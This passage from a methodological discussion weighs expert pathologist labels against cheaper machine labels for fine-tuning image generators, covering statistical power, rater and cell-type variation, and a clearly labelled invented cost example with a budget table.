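|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 60% | 150 | 210 | 160 |
| 75% and 65% | 330 | 940 | 370 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | Impossible | 2,450 |

Three experts cannot reliably detect a difference of 5 points, however many images they judge, because they may happen to see a smaller gap than most of their colleagues would. The figures for three experts are optimistic because the calculation treats the standard deviation as known.

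Cell types need similar treatment. Using the same number of images of each type for every generator prevents an easy type from favouring one of them. If the conclusion concerns only those 16 types, this is enough. If researchers test 20 skin diseases and want to draw conclusions about hundreds of others, the variation between diseases has the same effect as the variation between experts, and it can be large. In Sun and colleagues' study, the improvement ranged from 28 to 84 points between cell types, though chance explains part of that range because each type had only 25 images.

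A large number of judgements can make a study's sample look larger than it is. In the user study for *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), people gave 1,500 judgements of images for only 100 prompts. Repeated judgements of the same pair of images mostly reduce rater error and provide little evidence about other prompts.

Results also vary between training runs, so researchers would also have to repeat the fine-tuning several times with each source of labels to learn whether one is generally better than another. Pham and colleagues repeated their tests with 15 random seeds and found that the PickScore had a standard deviation of only about 0.01, but those repeats measure variation in generating images, not in training.

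### Equal numbers of labels and equal budgets

Comparing sources at the same number of labels shows which labels are more informative. A hospital with a fixed budget also needs to know which source gives better images for the money, which can be a different one. Karthik and colleagues estimate that Pick-a-Pic's human labels cost nearly $50,000, while labelling a dataset of similar size with reward models costs about $200. Chen and colleagues' pairs needed no new human labels and took about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card.

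An invented example shows how the budget can change the result. A pathologist costs $240 an hour and judges 120 images in that time, so each label costs $2. A vision-language judge costs 1 cent per label, after the pathologist has spent two hours writing and checking its criteria. The original generator makes 40% plausible images. With n labels, fine-tuning raises this to

- 40 + 50 · n/(n + 500) percent with expert labels
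- 40 + 30 · n/(n + 1,000) percent with machine labels

The formulas assume that machine labels are less informative than expert labels. They also assume that systematic mistakes in the machine labels limit the result to 70%, while expert labels could eventually bring it to 90%.

| Budget | Expert labels | Plausible images | Machine labels | Plausible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 120 | 50% | 0 | 40% |
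| $600 | 300 | 59% | 12,000 | 68% |
| $1,000 | 500 | 65% | 52,000 | 69% |
| $1,500 | 750 | 70% | 102,000 | 70% |
| $4,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 352,000 | 70% |

Machine labels overtake expert labels at a budget of about $490, just above the cost of setting up the judge. Expert labels move ahead again at about $1,460. With equal numbers of labels, expert labels would always do better. For example, 500 labels give 65% with the expert and 50% with the machine.

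The crossing points depend on the assumed curves. If the machine's limit were 85% instead of 70%, the expert would catch up only at a budget of about $8,900. If it were 50%, the machine would never lead. A real study could estimate the curves by training each generator on different numbers of labels, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The same comparison should include the mixture and count the cost of its expert labels.

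Evaluation may cost more than the training labels. At $2 per verdict, judging 150 images from each of the eight generators would cost $2,400 and take ten hours. Judging 1,250 from each would cost $20,000 and take 83 hours, before allowing for differences between experts.
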